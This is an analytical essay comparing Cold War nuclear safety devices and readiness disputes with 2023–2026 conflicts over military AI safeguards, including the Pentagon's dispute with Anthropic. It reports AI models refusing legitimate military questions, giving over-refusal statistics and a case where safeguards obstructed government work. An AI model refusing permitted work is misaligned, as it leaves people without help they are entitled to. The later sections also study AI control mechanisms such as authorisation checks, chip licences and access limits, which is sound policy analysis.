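These counts record only which aircraft and missiles were in place on one day a year, and they would have counted a missile with a jammed warhead as ready. They also describe peacetime, when nobody was attacking the headquarters that held the codes. SAC mainly feared that an order would arrive without the code after a Soviet strike, and peacetime alert rates can't show how likely that was.

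### Response times

General Power set a take-off time of 15 minutes for the alert bombers in 1957, and SAC tested its airborne command post against the same limit in 1960. Measured take-off times from before and after the locks are not public, nor are the times crews needed to enter a code. According to Blair, missiles could still launch within two minutes once SAC had introduced the codes, so the delay for Minuteman was at most about two minutes. A bomber crew could enter its code in flight and lose no time on the ground. The European units had the least time to spare, because they had to unlock their early weapons on the ground within the 15 minutes.

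SAC found larger time savings in dispersing its bombers. In the late 1950s and early 1960s it broke up its B-52 wings of 45 aircraft into wings of 15 and moved them to separate bases, partly to get the alert force into the air sooner. If a third of each wing stood alert and one bomber took off every minute, the last of 15 alert bombers at a large base would leave 14 minutes after the first, and the last of five at a smaller base would leave after four. The ten minutes saved are several times the delay that entering a code on the ground might plausibly have caused.

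According to Stevens, Army analysts studied simulated launches of the Pershing Ia, a battlefield missile stationed in Europe, and concluded that many of the reliability failures were human errors during the countdown. For its successor, the Pershing II, the Army therefore wanted crews to practise the countdown to one second before launch, using missiles on quick reaction alert with the motor igniters and a live warhead installed.

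In the exercise, the crew would enter simulated codes and safety signals, remove the pins that held the missile to its launcher, and turn the launch key, leaving the coded lock in the warhead closed. Stevens, who advised the safety committee reviewing the missile before its deployment, thought the idea so absurd that he had expected someone to drop it much earlier. He drafted a statement that the exercise lacked adequate protection against a nuclear detonation or a deliberate unauthorised launch. The committee rejected the statement by five votes to two, and it became an official minority opinion.

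The Army's reason for the exercise was readiness, and there was evidence that practice reduces errors. But the Army would have relied heavily on the warhead's lock to prevent a nuclear explosion if a crew launched the missile by mistake. The lock, which commanders had once feared would slow them down, also made it easier for them to justify a more realistic drill.

### Reliability, and how Strategic Command counts it

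Public evidence on duds is thin partly because of secrecy and partly because testing small samples can miss uncommon faults. The services and laboratories take weapons out of the stockpile and test their parts. Suppose they tested ten warheads of one type a year. A fault that disabled half of all warheads of that type would almost certainly show up within a year, since the chance of ten good results in a row would be 0.5¹⁰, or about one in 1,000. A fault that disabled one in 100 would have an even chance of showing up after about seven years.

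The Navy's experience with the W47 shows that a big fault can become public eventually. If the sensing switches or strong links had disabled a large share of the weapons that used them, somebody would probably have had to redesign or withdraw them too, and the accounts would mention it. A small loss of reliability could have gone unnoticed for years and would still be secret. Weaver calls the trade-off between safety and reliability "perceived", which is too dismissive for the W47. For the other devices, the evidence rules out only large losses.

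US Strategic Command, which took over nuclear operations from SAC, now counts mechanical failures and failures of procedure separately. Hayes (2026), in *ANALYSIS OF USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*, examined an instruction from June 2020 that he had obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. It defines two probabilities:

- Weapon system reliability is the chance that a warhead detonates at its intended target, leaving out the effects of enemy action.
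- Command and control procedures reliability is the chance that a crew receives a valid order and does everything needed to commit the weapon within the time limit.

The time for the procedures runs from when the message is sent to when the weapon is released, and includes decoding the message, checking that it is genuine and operating the permissive action link. A code that takes too long to enter would therefore lower procedural reliability, whereas a strong link that jams would lower weapon reliability.

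In their main calculation, planners estimate the probability that a weapon arrives by multiplying weapon reliability by the chances that it survives until launch, gets through defences and avoids striking terrain on the way. They also require the services to report procedural reliability to find faults and trends, but leave it out of this calculation.

Hayes gives the example of a missile with a weapon reliability of 0.90 whose crew has a 0.85 chance of receiving an order and acting on it. The chance that both the weapon and the crew succeed is 0.90 × 0.85 = 0.765. If a slow lock lowered the crew's chance to 0.84, the combined figure would fall to 0.756, but the planners' probability of arrival would not change. If a new strong link lowered weapon reliability from 0.90 to 0.899, the combined figure would fall by only about a tenth as much, but the loss would appear in the plan.

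Strategic Command withheld the actual values, so outsiders cannot use them to determine how much the locks reduce readiness. Each service also chooses its own method for calculating procedural reliability, subject to approval, which makes it hard to compare bombers with submarines. Under the instruction, flight tests should begin with a practice launch order where feasible, so some tests should cover the whole sequence from message to release.

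Hayes, who directs the Nautilus Institute, a research group, thinks such figures may give commanders false confidence. He cites Ashton Carter, later Secretary of Defense, who argued in 1987 that no single number can usefully describe the chance of getting a message through during a nuclear attack, because that chance changes from moment to moment as satellites fail, aircraft move and generators run out of fuel. If Carter was right, testing could establish how quickly a crew enters a code but not how often the code would reach them in a war.

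### The B61-5 on the F-4

The B61-5 bomb led to the best-documented conflict between a safety device and an alert force. It was the first weapon with the full ENDS design, and the Air Force planned to carry it on the F-4, an ageing fighter-bomber that stood quick reaction alert in Europe. The F-4 lacked the equipment to send the bomb its pre-arming signals after take-off, and unless something replaced those signals, the bomb would fail to detonate.

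The Air Force had dealt with this in its requirements for the bomb. It had Sandia put a two-way switch on the outside of the casing that let a person on the ground bypass one of the bomb's two safety components. Under the rules the Air Force proposed in late 1977, crews would set the switch to bypass when they loaded the bomb and leave it there for the entire alert period.

On 23 December 1977 Sandia objected in a letter to the Department of Energy's office for military applications. It argued that the bypass removed the part that protected the bomb against faults in the aircraft, and that there was no compelling operational need for it. Over the previous four years, F-4s had experienced at least five incidents of stray voltage, one of which had operated a safety component in a bomb.

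Assuming each component had a failure rate of one in 1,000, two together would meet the one-in-a-million limit for accidents that Walske had set in 1968. Bypassing one would raise the probability to one in 1,000, a thousand times the limit.

The Department of Energy's office then took offence at the letter and told Sandia to send its comments through the department's Albuquerque office, which had already approved interim rules. Jack Howard, Sandia's executive vice-president, sent a strongly worded protest. His draft warned that the rules might end up with no civilian signature, which he called "unfortunate if not illegal". Stevens persuaded him to replace "illegal" with "contrary to statutory intent".

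The law allowed such disputes to arise. A Defense Department directive let the Secretary of Defense approve interim rules without waiting for the civilian agency to agree, if deploying the weapons was operationally necessary. The department and the agency had also disagreed since the late 1950s about whether final rules needed the agency's agreement or only its comments.

At Stevens's suggestion, the Department of Energy sent a team to an air base in West Germany to watch the planned operations. The team recommended approving the rules. Leon Smith, the Sandia director on the team, added his own technical opinion that crews did not need to bypass the component at loading to meet the readiness timeline. He thought they should bypass it at the last opportunity before take-off. Sandia did not take the disagreement higher, partly because the F-4's nuclear mission was nearing its end, according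 to Stevens.

Smith's proposal would have kept the component working through days or weeks of waiting. It would have protected less than the hours suggest, because stray voltage is most likely when the aircraft's power is on, including the minutes before take-off. In a hurried launch, someone would also have had to remember to turn a switch on the bomb itself, or the pilot would have flown to his target with a dud. One such lapse in 100 launches would have used up the entire failure allowance that designers had adopted in the early 1950s. A checklist and a second person could have reduced that risk, and Smith, who had gone to the base, judged that there was time.

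There was thus a readiness argument for bypassing the component, but readiness did not create the problem. The Air Force could have avoided the choice between a bypassed component and a possible dud by equipping the F-4 to send the signals. It had decided while the bomb was still being designed to work around the old aircraft, probably because refitting a fighter near the end of its nuclear role did not seem worth the money.

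### Alert lost because weapons were unsafe

Weak safety features could also reduce readiness, and some of these reductions are better documented than those the services feared the devices would cause.

After Sandia found that radio or radar signals might defeat one of the B27 bomb's main safety barriers, the bombs went into inert storage until engineers had replaced the part. During that time commanders could not use them, no matter how quickly crews could have loaded them.

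After the one-point safety findings of 1959, crews had to handle several weapon types under severe restrictions. The Air Force also pulled the unmodified Mark 39 Mod 2 bombs after Goldsboro. The end of airborne alert in 1968 affected relatively few aircraft. SAC had 12 B-52s in the air at the end of 1965, but only four at the end of 1967, when it had 223 bombers on ground alert. The bombers lost their SRAMs in 1990, but SAC still had all 53 required bombers on alert that December.

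A withdrawal usually comes without warning and covers every weapon of the type. Suppose that the 760 bombs in the earlier example had to come off alert together for three months. That would cost 760 × 13 = 9,880 bomb-weeks, compared with 1,520 for the planned retrofit. On these invented figures, a commander who cared only about readiness should have preferred the retrofit if he thought the chance of a forced withdrawal was above

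1,520 / 9,880 ≈ 15 per cent.

Spare bombs and weapons of other types would reduce both losses. Carl Carlson made a similar argument in 1959, when he warned that an accident could disastrously reduce readiness.

Sometimes a safety device allowed an alert posture that would otherwise have been hard to justify. When SAC put capsule bombs on alert with the capsules already in their insertion mechanisms, Sandia added environmental sensing devices to the mechanisms' electrical circuits, which restored some of the lost protection while the bombs stayed on alert. But no device removed all the risk. Brodie, in the 1987 history summarised by the National Security Archive, wrote that because of the perceived need to keep weapons assembled and combat-ready, the government could not claim "in an absolute sense" that it took every action to make them safe.

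### Readiness, money or jurisdiction

No one is on record as opposing ALT 197 or the W47 mechanism, which leaves six disputes to sort by motive. Sorting them is a matter of judgement because officials seldom wrote down a single reason.

Readiness was the main argument in three of the disputes. The Joint Chiefs feared that codes would not reach troops in Europe, SAC and the Navy made the same argument about their own forces, and the Army wanted its Pershing crews to practise on live missiles. The argument delayed safety devices for many years only in the long-range forces. Kennedy overrode the Joint Chiefs, and the Pershing dispute concerned a drill, so it did not delay any device.

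Money explains more of the two disputes over ENDS than readiness does. The Pentagon accepted the retrofits in principle in 1979 but would not let them interfere with new weapons, and the Air Force worked around the F-4 without re-equipping it. Conflicts over jurisdiction also slowed progress in both disputes. Officials in Washington resented a laboratory judging weapons that the services already held, and in the F-4 dispute the Department of Energy restricted who could object.

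The dispute over the sensing switches is harder to classify. The Army said it was concerned about reliability, but it kept rejecting the switches after Sandia had moved their operation to the launch phase, which suggests that jurisdiction mattered at least as much.

Much of this evidence comes from Sandia's engineers, who recorded their opponents' delays in detail but had less access to the services' private reasoning. The motives also overlap, since a general who wanted to spend money on a new bomber instead of an old bomb could honestly believe he was protecting readiness five years later.

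SAC may not have held the readiness objection very firmly, since it adopted codes on Minuteman in 1977, when they saved money. At the end of every year from then until 1990, it still had at least 898 Minuteman missiles on alert. But its communications had improved since the early 1960s, so depending on an outside code may have been less risky by 1977.

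## Disputes over safeguards on military AI, 2023 to 2026

Arguments about readiness have returned with artificial intelligence (AI). The US armed forces now use large language models, and in late 2025 the Defense Department (also called the Department of War since that September) pressed Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to drop its limits on military use. Anthropic kept two of the limits, and in March 2026 the department barred Anthropic's products from defence contracts.

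Four kinds of safeguard come up in these disputes, and each affects readiness differently.

| Safeguard | Who controls it | How it works | What it can cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human approval | The military | A person decides whether a weapon attacks | The time that person takes |
| Model refusal | The developer, through training | The model declines a request | The user gets no answer |
| Filters | Whoever runs the model | Separate software checks requests or answers and may block them | Latency (added delay) and wrongly blocked requests |
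| Contract terms | The developer and the customer | The customer promises not to use the model in certain ways | Some lawful uses need a new agreement |

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic trains its Claude models to follow human values and intentions, and its commercial service has filters that can step in when they detect harmful activity. Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, has only a monitor that records risk scores. The monitor can't block anything, and Anthropic can't see the scores. The limits on military use were purely contractual, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see what the department did with the model.

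### Directive 3000.09

The main American rule on human control of weapons is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter signed the first version in November 2012, and a later deputy secretary, Kathleen Hicks, approved the current one, which took effect on 25 January 2023. Designers must leave commanders and operators an appropriate level of human judgment over the use of force, but the directive does not fix that level or require a person to approve each attack. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The directive exempts supervised systems that defend crewed bases and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks from that review, so it already makes some allowance for the need to respond quickly.

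Michael Horowitz, the official responsible for the 2023 revision of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, told Breaking Defense (2023) and other reporters that the directive does not prohibit any particular weapon and that the revision was "not a major policy change". DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reported that the directive does not cover unarmed platforms, munitions that an operator guides remotely, or autonomous cyber capabilities. A language model that helps an analyst pick targets is not obviously a weapon system either. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, discusses treating the whole chain of software from detection to attack as a weapon, which would require new definitions.

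A presidential memorandum of June 2026, NSPM-11, ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. If the memorandum dates from 5 June, as CSIS reports, the update was due by 3 September. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, written after the memorandum, described the update as still pending and warned that officials and critics were using "autonomous weapons" to mean different things.

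### Speed and "imperfect alignment"

In a strategy memorandum signed on 9 January 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that the Department of War had to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", but he did not estimate either risk (Department of War, 2026). Alignment is the work of making an AI system act as its developers and users intend.

Several of Hegseth's instructions shortened the time available for checks. He wanted the newest models in use within 30 days of their public release. He listed testing, certification and permission to connect new systems among the possible "blockers", and set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that could waive any requirement not laid down by statute. He did not mention Directive 3000.09, which is departmental policy rather than statute, but he ordered officials to bring all existing AI guidance into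 line with the memorandum.

He also wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Officials had 180 days, until 8 July 2026, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. The clause changes only contract terms, so a model trained to refuse questions about explosives will still refuse them unless its developer also changes the model.

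### The limits Anthropic kept

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. The company received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it received an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than those for ordinary customers and allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. The terms had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

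In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the department discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's general AI platform. The department asked for a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, and Emil Michael, the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering, exchanged emails and draft contract language from December to early March.

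On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Amodei and told him that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and that Anthropic's concerns were "understandable". But he gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it did not, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a company from defence contracts, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

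At 3:47 p.m. on the day of the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving departments that depended on it six months to do so. About an hour later, Hegseth wrote that Anthropic's terms would never outweigh "the safety, the readiness, or the lives of American troops". He announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company. Justice Department lawyers later described a narrower ban, telling the court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Department of War, according to the legal summary *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*.

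### The department's case

Michael gave the department's reasons in a four-page memorandum dated 2 March. He objected that Anthropic's terms would constrain the department "beyond what is in the law" and wrote that the company wanted an approval role in operational decisions. In a later declaration, he said Anthropic's leaders had stated at a 4 December meeting that officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. During an attack, that call could take longer than commanders had.

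Michael was also concerned about how Anthropic would behave in a war. He said that an Anthropic executive, talking to one of the department's software suppliers, had questioned the use of Claude in an active operation. He described AI models as "acutely vulnerable to manipulation" and feared that a hostile supplier could disable one or change its behaviour during fighting. At oral argument in May, the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, said the main issue was trust and spoke of a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

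Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military", which he said belonged to the President and the American people. According to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*, the Pentagon has said that it does not intend to use Claude for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. It therefore had little immediate need for the uses Anthropic prohibited, but it had reason to care who could decide such questions later. A military that adopts each new model within 30 days also has to trust the developer's training every time.

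### Anthropic's case

Amodei wrote that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the consequences of a mistake, and that the proposed limits came from knowledge of the model's "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". On surveillance, he argued that a promise to stay within the law would not be enough because AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address. Anthropic also told the court that removing the limits would contradict its "deeply held values", which partly supports the department's complaint that the company was imposing its own views and not just giving technical advice.

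Amodei denied wanting a role in military operations. He said the company had never objected to a particular operation or tried to restrict the use of its models case by case. Before the designation, he told the department that he did not object to the operation Michael had mentioned. Anthropic presented unrebutted evidence that it could not access, alter or shut down a model once the department had it. The department and its cloud providers tested each new version before approving it for use. Amodei offered to help the department switch suppliers if it wanted to.

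The government's conduct raised doubts about how dangerous it thought Anthropic was. Three days before the designation, Hegseth considered declaring the company essential to national security. On 4 March, two days after calling Anthropic an unacceptable threat, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote that "we are very close here". In April, officials began discussing how agencies could use Mythos, a new Anthropic model.

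Because the limits were only contractual, they could not have made Claude fail in battle, and they would not have stopped an official who decided to ignore them. Anthropic could have sued or declined to renew the contract if it had found out, but it could not see how the department used the model.

### Two courts and two statutes

The department had used two laws to exclude Anthropic, so the company sued in two courts on 9 March. In California, Judge Rita Lin (2026) issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March that restored the situation before 27 February but left the department free to choose a different supplier. In Washington, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused on 8 April to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed financial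 harm to "a single private company" against court interference in military procurement during a war.

In her final ruling on 27 August, Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for criticising it, and had penalised the company without first giving it a hearing. The law in her case, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a national security system. By the time she ruled, the department had backed away from its claim that Anthropic had secret access to deployed models. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose inner workings are opaque.

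On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the government under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that this law covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person", and the majority held that a supplier need not be hostile to count as a risk. The judges concluded that the designation resulted from Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, not its public advocacy. They treated the department's failure to follow the required procedure beforehand as harmless error.

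The two courts read largely the same record differently. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's summary, the appeals court relied on two pieces of evidence. Researchers at one agency had put questions to Claude that it declined to answer, and Anthropic had described a possible operation as a breach of its terms. The court found it reasonable for the department to fear that lives would be lost if the model refused during an operation. The refusals probably occurred in a 2025 incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version of Claude. Anthropic worked with the agency to resolve the problem. The incident shows that a developer's safeguards can obstruct legitimate government work, but it is much weaker evidence about Claude Gov and had nothing to do with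 the two contractual limits.

The majority's argument about training was better. Anthropic could not access a deployed model, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the court thought it enough that the company had trained the model and could in theory supply updates. This reasoning would apply to almost any developer whose model the department uses. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, would have required malice under this law too, according to Steptoe. The Clearinghouse summarises her as arguing that Anthropic did fit the definition of a risk, but this is probably a mistake, since it would be an odd reason to dissent.

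Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raised no broad legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably grant a rehearing. The designation under the 2018 act stands until a court or the department changes it, while Lin's permanent injunction blocks the one under § 3252. The department had set itself a deadline of 30 September to end all work involving Anthropic.

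The June presidential memorandum bans the use of advanced AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities" against US citizens, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. The ban does not settle the disagreement with Anthropic, because Anthropic's concern about surveillance was largely that current law might permit it. The memorandum also allows the government to end contracts with suppliers that repeatedly act against administration policy.

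### What other developers accepted

Hegseth told Anthropic in February that many other vendors had never raised such concerns and "would never hold any veto power" over the department. He was negotiating at the time, and his remark does not show which terms Google, xAI or any other company had signed. His January memorandum would require suppliers to accept the "any lawful use" clause in new contracts.

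OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. The agreement reportedly included a "safety layer", which could mean filters, refusals or something else. Amodei called this "safety theater" in an internal memorandum, but he was describing a competitor on the day Anthropic had lost the customer. A safety layer can coexist with an "any lawful use" clause because one is a technical control and the other a contract term, but a filter might block a request that the contract allows.

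Employees of OpenAI and Google, in their personal capacities, filed a brief in the D.C. Circuit supporting Anthropic. So did a group of former service secretaries and retired senior officers. The AI industry and former leaders of the armed forces were therefore each divided over the department's demand.

### How often models refuse

Two studies published in 2026 measured how often language models refuse military questions and got very different results. In *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) tested 31 public models and three military ones on 221 questions that US Army veterans had written without AI help. The researchers had asked the veterans for realistic, common questions that a model might consider unsafe. They work for EdgeRunner AI, which builds military models and so benefits if general-purpose ones look unsuitable.

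The researchers searched each reply for phrases such as "I can't" and used a separate model to sort the replies that contained one into categories. A refusal cited safety or policy, while a deflection avoided the question, for example with a very general answer. Blank replies had their own category because they probably came from filters.

| Model | Answered | Refused | Deflected | Blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
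| DeepSeek R1 | 66.7% | 25.8% | 6.2% | 1.4% |
| EdgeRunner Medium | 63.7% | 33.8% | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46.6% | 33.5% | 6.5% | 12.8% |
| Grok 4 | 42.1% | 45.1% | 12.8% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.0% | 60.3% | 1.2% | 0.5% |
| GPT 5.2 | 4.2% | 95.2% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| EdgeRunner 20B | 3.0% | 96.7% | 0.3% | 0.0% |

The small remainder lacked the information to answer. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had the highest refusal rate, at 98.2 per cent. EdgeRunner's own 20B model refused almost as often, and the company's decision to publish that result suggests that advertising was not its only aim. The result also shows that military training alone does not remove refusals. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's blank replies matter because the customer might be able to remove their cause without retraining the model. FitzGerald and his colleagues thought filters would be fairly easy to switch off for a military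 deployment.

Johns, Jin and colleagues (2026) found in *ARMOR 2025* that AI models rarely refused questions about military rules and ethics. The team, based at Virginia Tech and partly funded by the US Office of Naval Research, used Claude, GPT and Gemini models to turn passages from military manuals on the law of war, rules of engagement and ethics into multiple-choice questions. After removing duplicates and checking the questions by hand, they had 519. Six of the models they tested refused between 0.4 and 1.7 per cent of the questions, and the rest refused none. The researchers had removed violent wording by hand so that refusals would not simply be reactions to keywords, but words such as "engage" and "hostile intent" apparently still triggered some.

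DeepSeek R1, which appears in both studies, refused 25.8 per cent of the veterans' questions but only 7 of the 519 about military rules, or 1.3 per cent. Most of that difference must come from the questions. The veterans had deliberately collected difficult ones, whereas choosing between three printed answers about proportionality is a much safer request than many a soldier might make.

The rate in daily use depends on how common the difficult questions are. If they made up one question in 100 and the rest resembled Johns's, DeepSeek R1 would refuse

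(0.01 × 0.258) + (0.99 × 0.013) ≈ 1.5 per cent.

If they made up one in ten, the rate would be about 3.8 per cent. Neither study measured that share or tested Claude Gov, and developers have released newer models since. Johns and her colleagues argue that even rare refusals matter because they tend to concentrate in high-stakes situations, such as questions about when to engage a target.

A model that answers can also be wrong. In the Virginia Tech study, the weakest model chose the wrong rule almost one time in five, and the strongest about one time in 20. A staff officer usually notices a refusal at once, but may act on a wrong answer about the treatment of prisoners. A refusal rate alone is therefore a poor measure of how useful or dangerous a model is to the military.

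### Seconds, minutes and the time available

These studies counted refusals but did not time filters or human approvals, so they cannot show whether either is too slow for combat. How much a delay matters depends on the task. Suppose a ship's radar detects a missile 30 kilometres away, approaching at 300 metres a second, which gives the crew 100 seconds to respond. A filter that takes half a second uses 0.5 per cent of that time, while a person who takes 20 seconds to approve the response uses 20 per cent. If an AI system consults a filtered model ten times in a row, the filtering alone takes five seconds.

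When staff plan a strike over six hours, the same 20 seconds and the filter hardly matter. A refusal could still be a serious problem if an officer has to redo the work by hand. Ten minutes is less than 3 per cent of six hours, but longer than the whole engagement in the missile example.

In cyber defence, the number of decisions may matter more than how long each one takes. If software flags 100 suspicious events a minute and a person needs 30 seconds to approve each response, it takes 50 people to keep up. Commanders might instead approve the rules in advance and let the software respond by itself. Directive 3000.09 would not govern that choice, because it excludes autonomous cyber capabilities.

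## Which nuclear lessons apply to AI safeguards

Nuclear safety devices and AI safeguards can both stop an order from taking effect, and military officials have objected to both on the grounds that they reduce readiness. The comparison fits some safeguards much better than others. A check on who approved an action resembles a coded lock, and a limit on what a system can physically reach resembles a strong link. A refusal based on the content of a request has no close nuclear counterpart.

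### Authorisation checks and coded locks

An authorisation check lets an AI system act only after a designated person approves, for example with a digital signature that nobody else can produce. Like a permissive action link (PAL) on a nuclear weapon, the check does not test whether an order is wise, and it blocks even a valid order if the approval never arrives.

Enemy jamming makes that weakness more serious. In ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, Michael Horowitz, who was responsible for the 2023 revision of Directive 3000.09, described Ukrainian weapons that can finish an attack on their own if jamming cuts their data link in the last kilometre. Such a weapon might carry a library of targets that its commander had approved in advance, much as Eisenhower gave some officers advance authority to use nuclear weapons. The commander would lose control of the weapon once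 the link failed.

Who held the codes to the European locks mattered more than how the locks worked. Emil Michael treated Anthropic as a code-holder when he complained that officials would have to call the company for an exception. But the company said it had no "kill switch" for deployed models, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). Its contract terms were closer to the NATO custody agreements of 1960, which made the United States responsible for the bombs but gave it no device to stop an ally from using them.

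The clearest proposal to copy nuclear locks is in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a report on regulating AI through the chips it needs. It describes a speculative scheme for the riskiest training runs, the long computations that produce new models. The chips would start a run only after every required party, such as a regulator and an independent auditor, had signed the request. The report cites PALs as a precedent because they require several authorised people to unlock a weapon.

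This fits the early European locks, for which, according to Schlosser, two custodians each knew two of the code's four digits. But both custodians served a government that wanted the weapon to work when the President ordered its use, while an outside party with a veto over a training run might prefer that the run never happened. The report itself warns that such vetoes could concentrate power and block useful progress.

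*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review of such proposals, found no prototype. The open questions include how to manage the keys, what to do when a signatory does not respond and how much latency the approvals would add. Latency is probably the smallest problem, since two days of approvals would add 2 per cent to a 100-day run. Lemnitzer raised the problem of an unresponsive signatory when discussing the European locks.

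A related proposal would give each chip a licence that a regulator renews periodically. The chip would stop or slow down if its licence expired. In Feaver's terms, a force that depended on such chips would fail impotent if it lost contact with the regulator for long enough. An attacker could also try to use the shut-off mechanism against the chips' owner.

### Limits on reach and strong links

Limiting what an AI model can access or control works whatever the model produces. Software that can read only one database cannot alter another, and a drone cannot fire if its weapon release runs through a separate open switch. Similarly, Sandia's engineers adopted strong links because they could not predict everything a burned circuit might do. Large AI models present a comparable problem, as *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) describes them as often being "black boxes" with unexpected behaviour.

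*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* includes a hardware version of this idea. Chips would exchange data at full speed within an authorised group but much more slowly with chips outside it, so nobody could connect enough chips for a very large training run. Like a strong link, this limit would not depend on interpreting what the user was doing. It could also slow legitimate work that needs many chips.

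Unlike stray electricity, a human attacker searches for ways around a barrier, and an AI agent may find a route its designers overlooked. A bomb also needs very few entrances to its exclusion region, while an AI system becomes more useful as it gains access to more databases and equipment. If each of 20 connections had an independent one-in-1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw, the chance of at least one such flaw would be about 2 per cent.

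Weak links transfer less well to AI. Walske's limits let designers sacrifice a bomb's reliability in a crash or fire, because nobody needed the bomb to work afterwards. But commanders may need an AI system most when it is damaged or jammed. If it shut down whenever it lost contact, an enemy could disable it by jamming its communications.

### Refusals and the meaning of a request

An AI model that refuses requests because of their content has to distinguish dangerous requests from similar harmless ones. A bomb disposal team and a saboteur might ask the same question about an explosive. In the nuclear forces, people made this kind of judgement. For example, the Navy changed its procedures in the 1990s so that submarine crews would not immediately obey a launch order that arrived without warning.

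Some wrongly blocked requests may be unavoidable in principle. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a gatekeeper that must decide from a program's code whether to let it run. The program must never perform a forbidden action. Suppose someone submits a program that searches for a solution to a puzzle and performs the forbidden action only if it finds one. This program is safe exactly when the puzzle has no solution. A rulebook that could certify every safe program would therefore settle whether any such puzzle has a solution, and Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can do that.

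The gatekeeper can catch every violation by watching the program run. If it must decide in advance and never admit an unsafe program, it will hold back some safe ones. When programs have a time limit, the gatekeeper can decide every case by running the program until the limit. For some programs, no reliable check is much faster than that, so certainty requires a delay.

The theorem covers the worst case, and it concerns computer programs, not soldiers' questions. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, Pérez-Acle found that the difficulty came from programs designed to cause it and was not typical. The theorem therefore does not explain why some models refused most of the veterans' questions. His proposed remedy is still useful, because it lets a gatekeeper keep a checkable list that includes everything it must allow and nothing it must block, without deciding every case in between.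 A military system could answer routine requests from such a list and send the doubtful ones to a person.

### A 30-second engagement

*Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026), from the Washington research institute CNAS, examines how people will keep control of war fought at machine speed. Response time also came up in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. The two sides gave very different accounts of a key discussion, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon's showdown with Anthropic* (2026).

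Suppose an air-defence crew must fire within 30 seconds of the first warning for the shot to help. A person takes 5 seconds to approve the shot. The crew's AI system wrongly refuses 1 per cent of valid requests, and after a refusal the crew needs another 10 seconds to fire by hand.

| Time for all other steps | Total with approval | Total with approval and a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 12 seconds | 17 seconds: in time | 27 seconds: in time |
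| 20 seconds | 25 seconds: in time | 35 seconds: too late |
| 27 seconds | 32 seconds: too late | 42 seconds: too late |

In the 12-second case, neither safeguard changes the outcome. In the 20-second case, the approval step doesn't make any shot too late, but refusals delay one valid shot in 100 too long. In the 27-second case, the approval step makes every shot too late, so eliminating refusals would not help.

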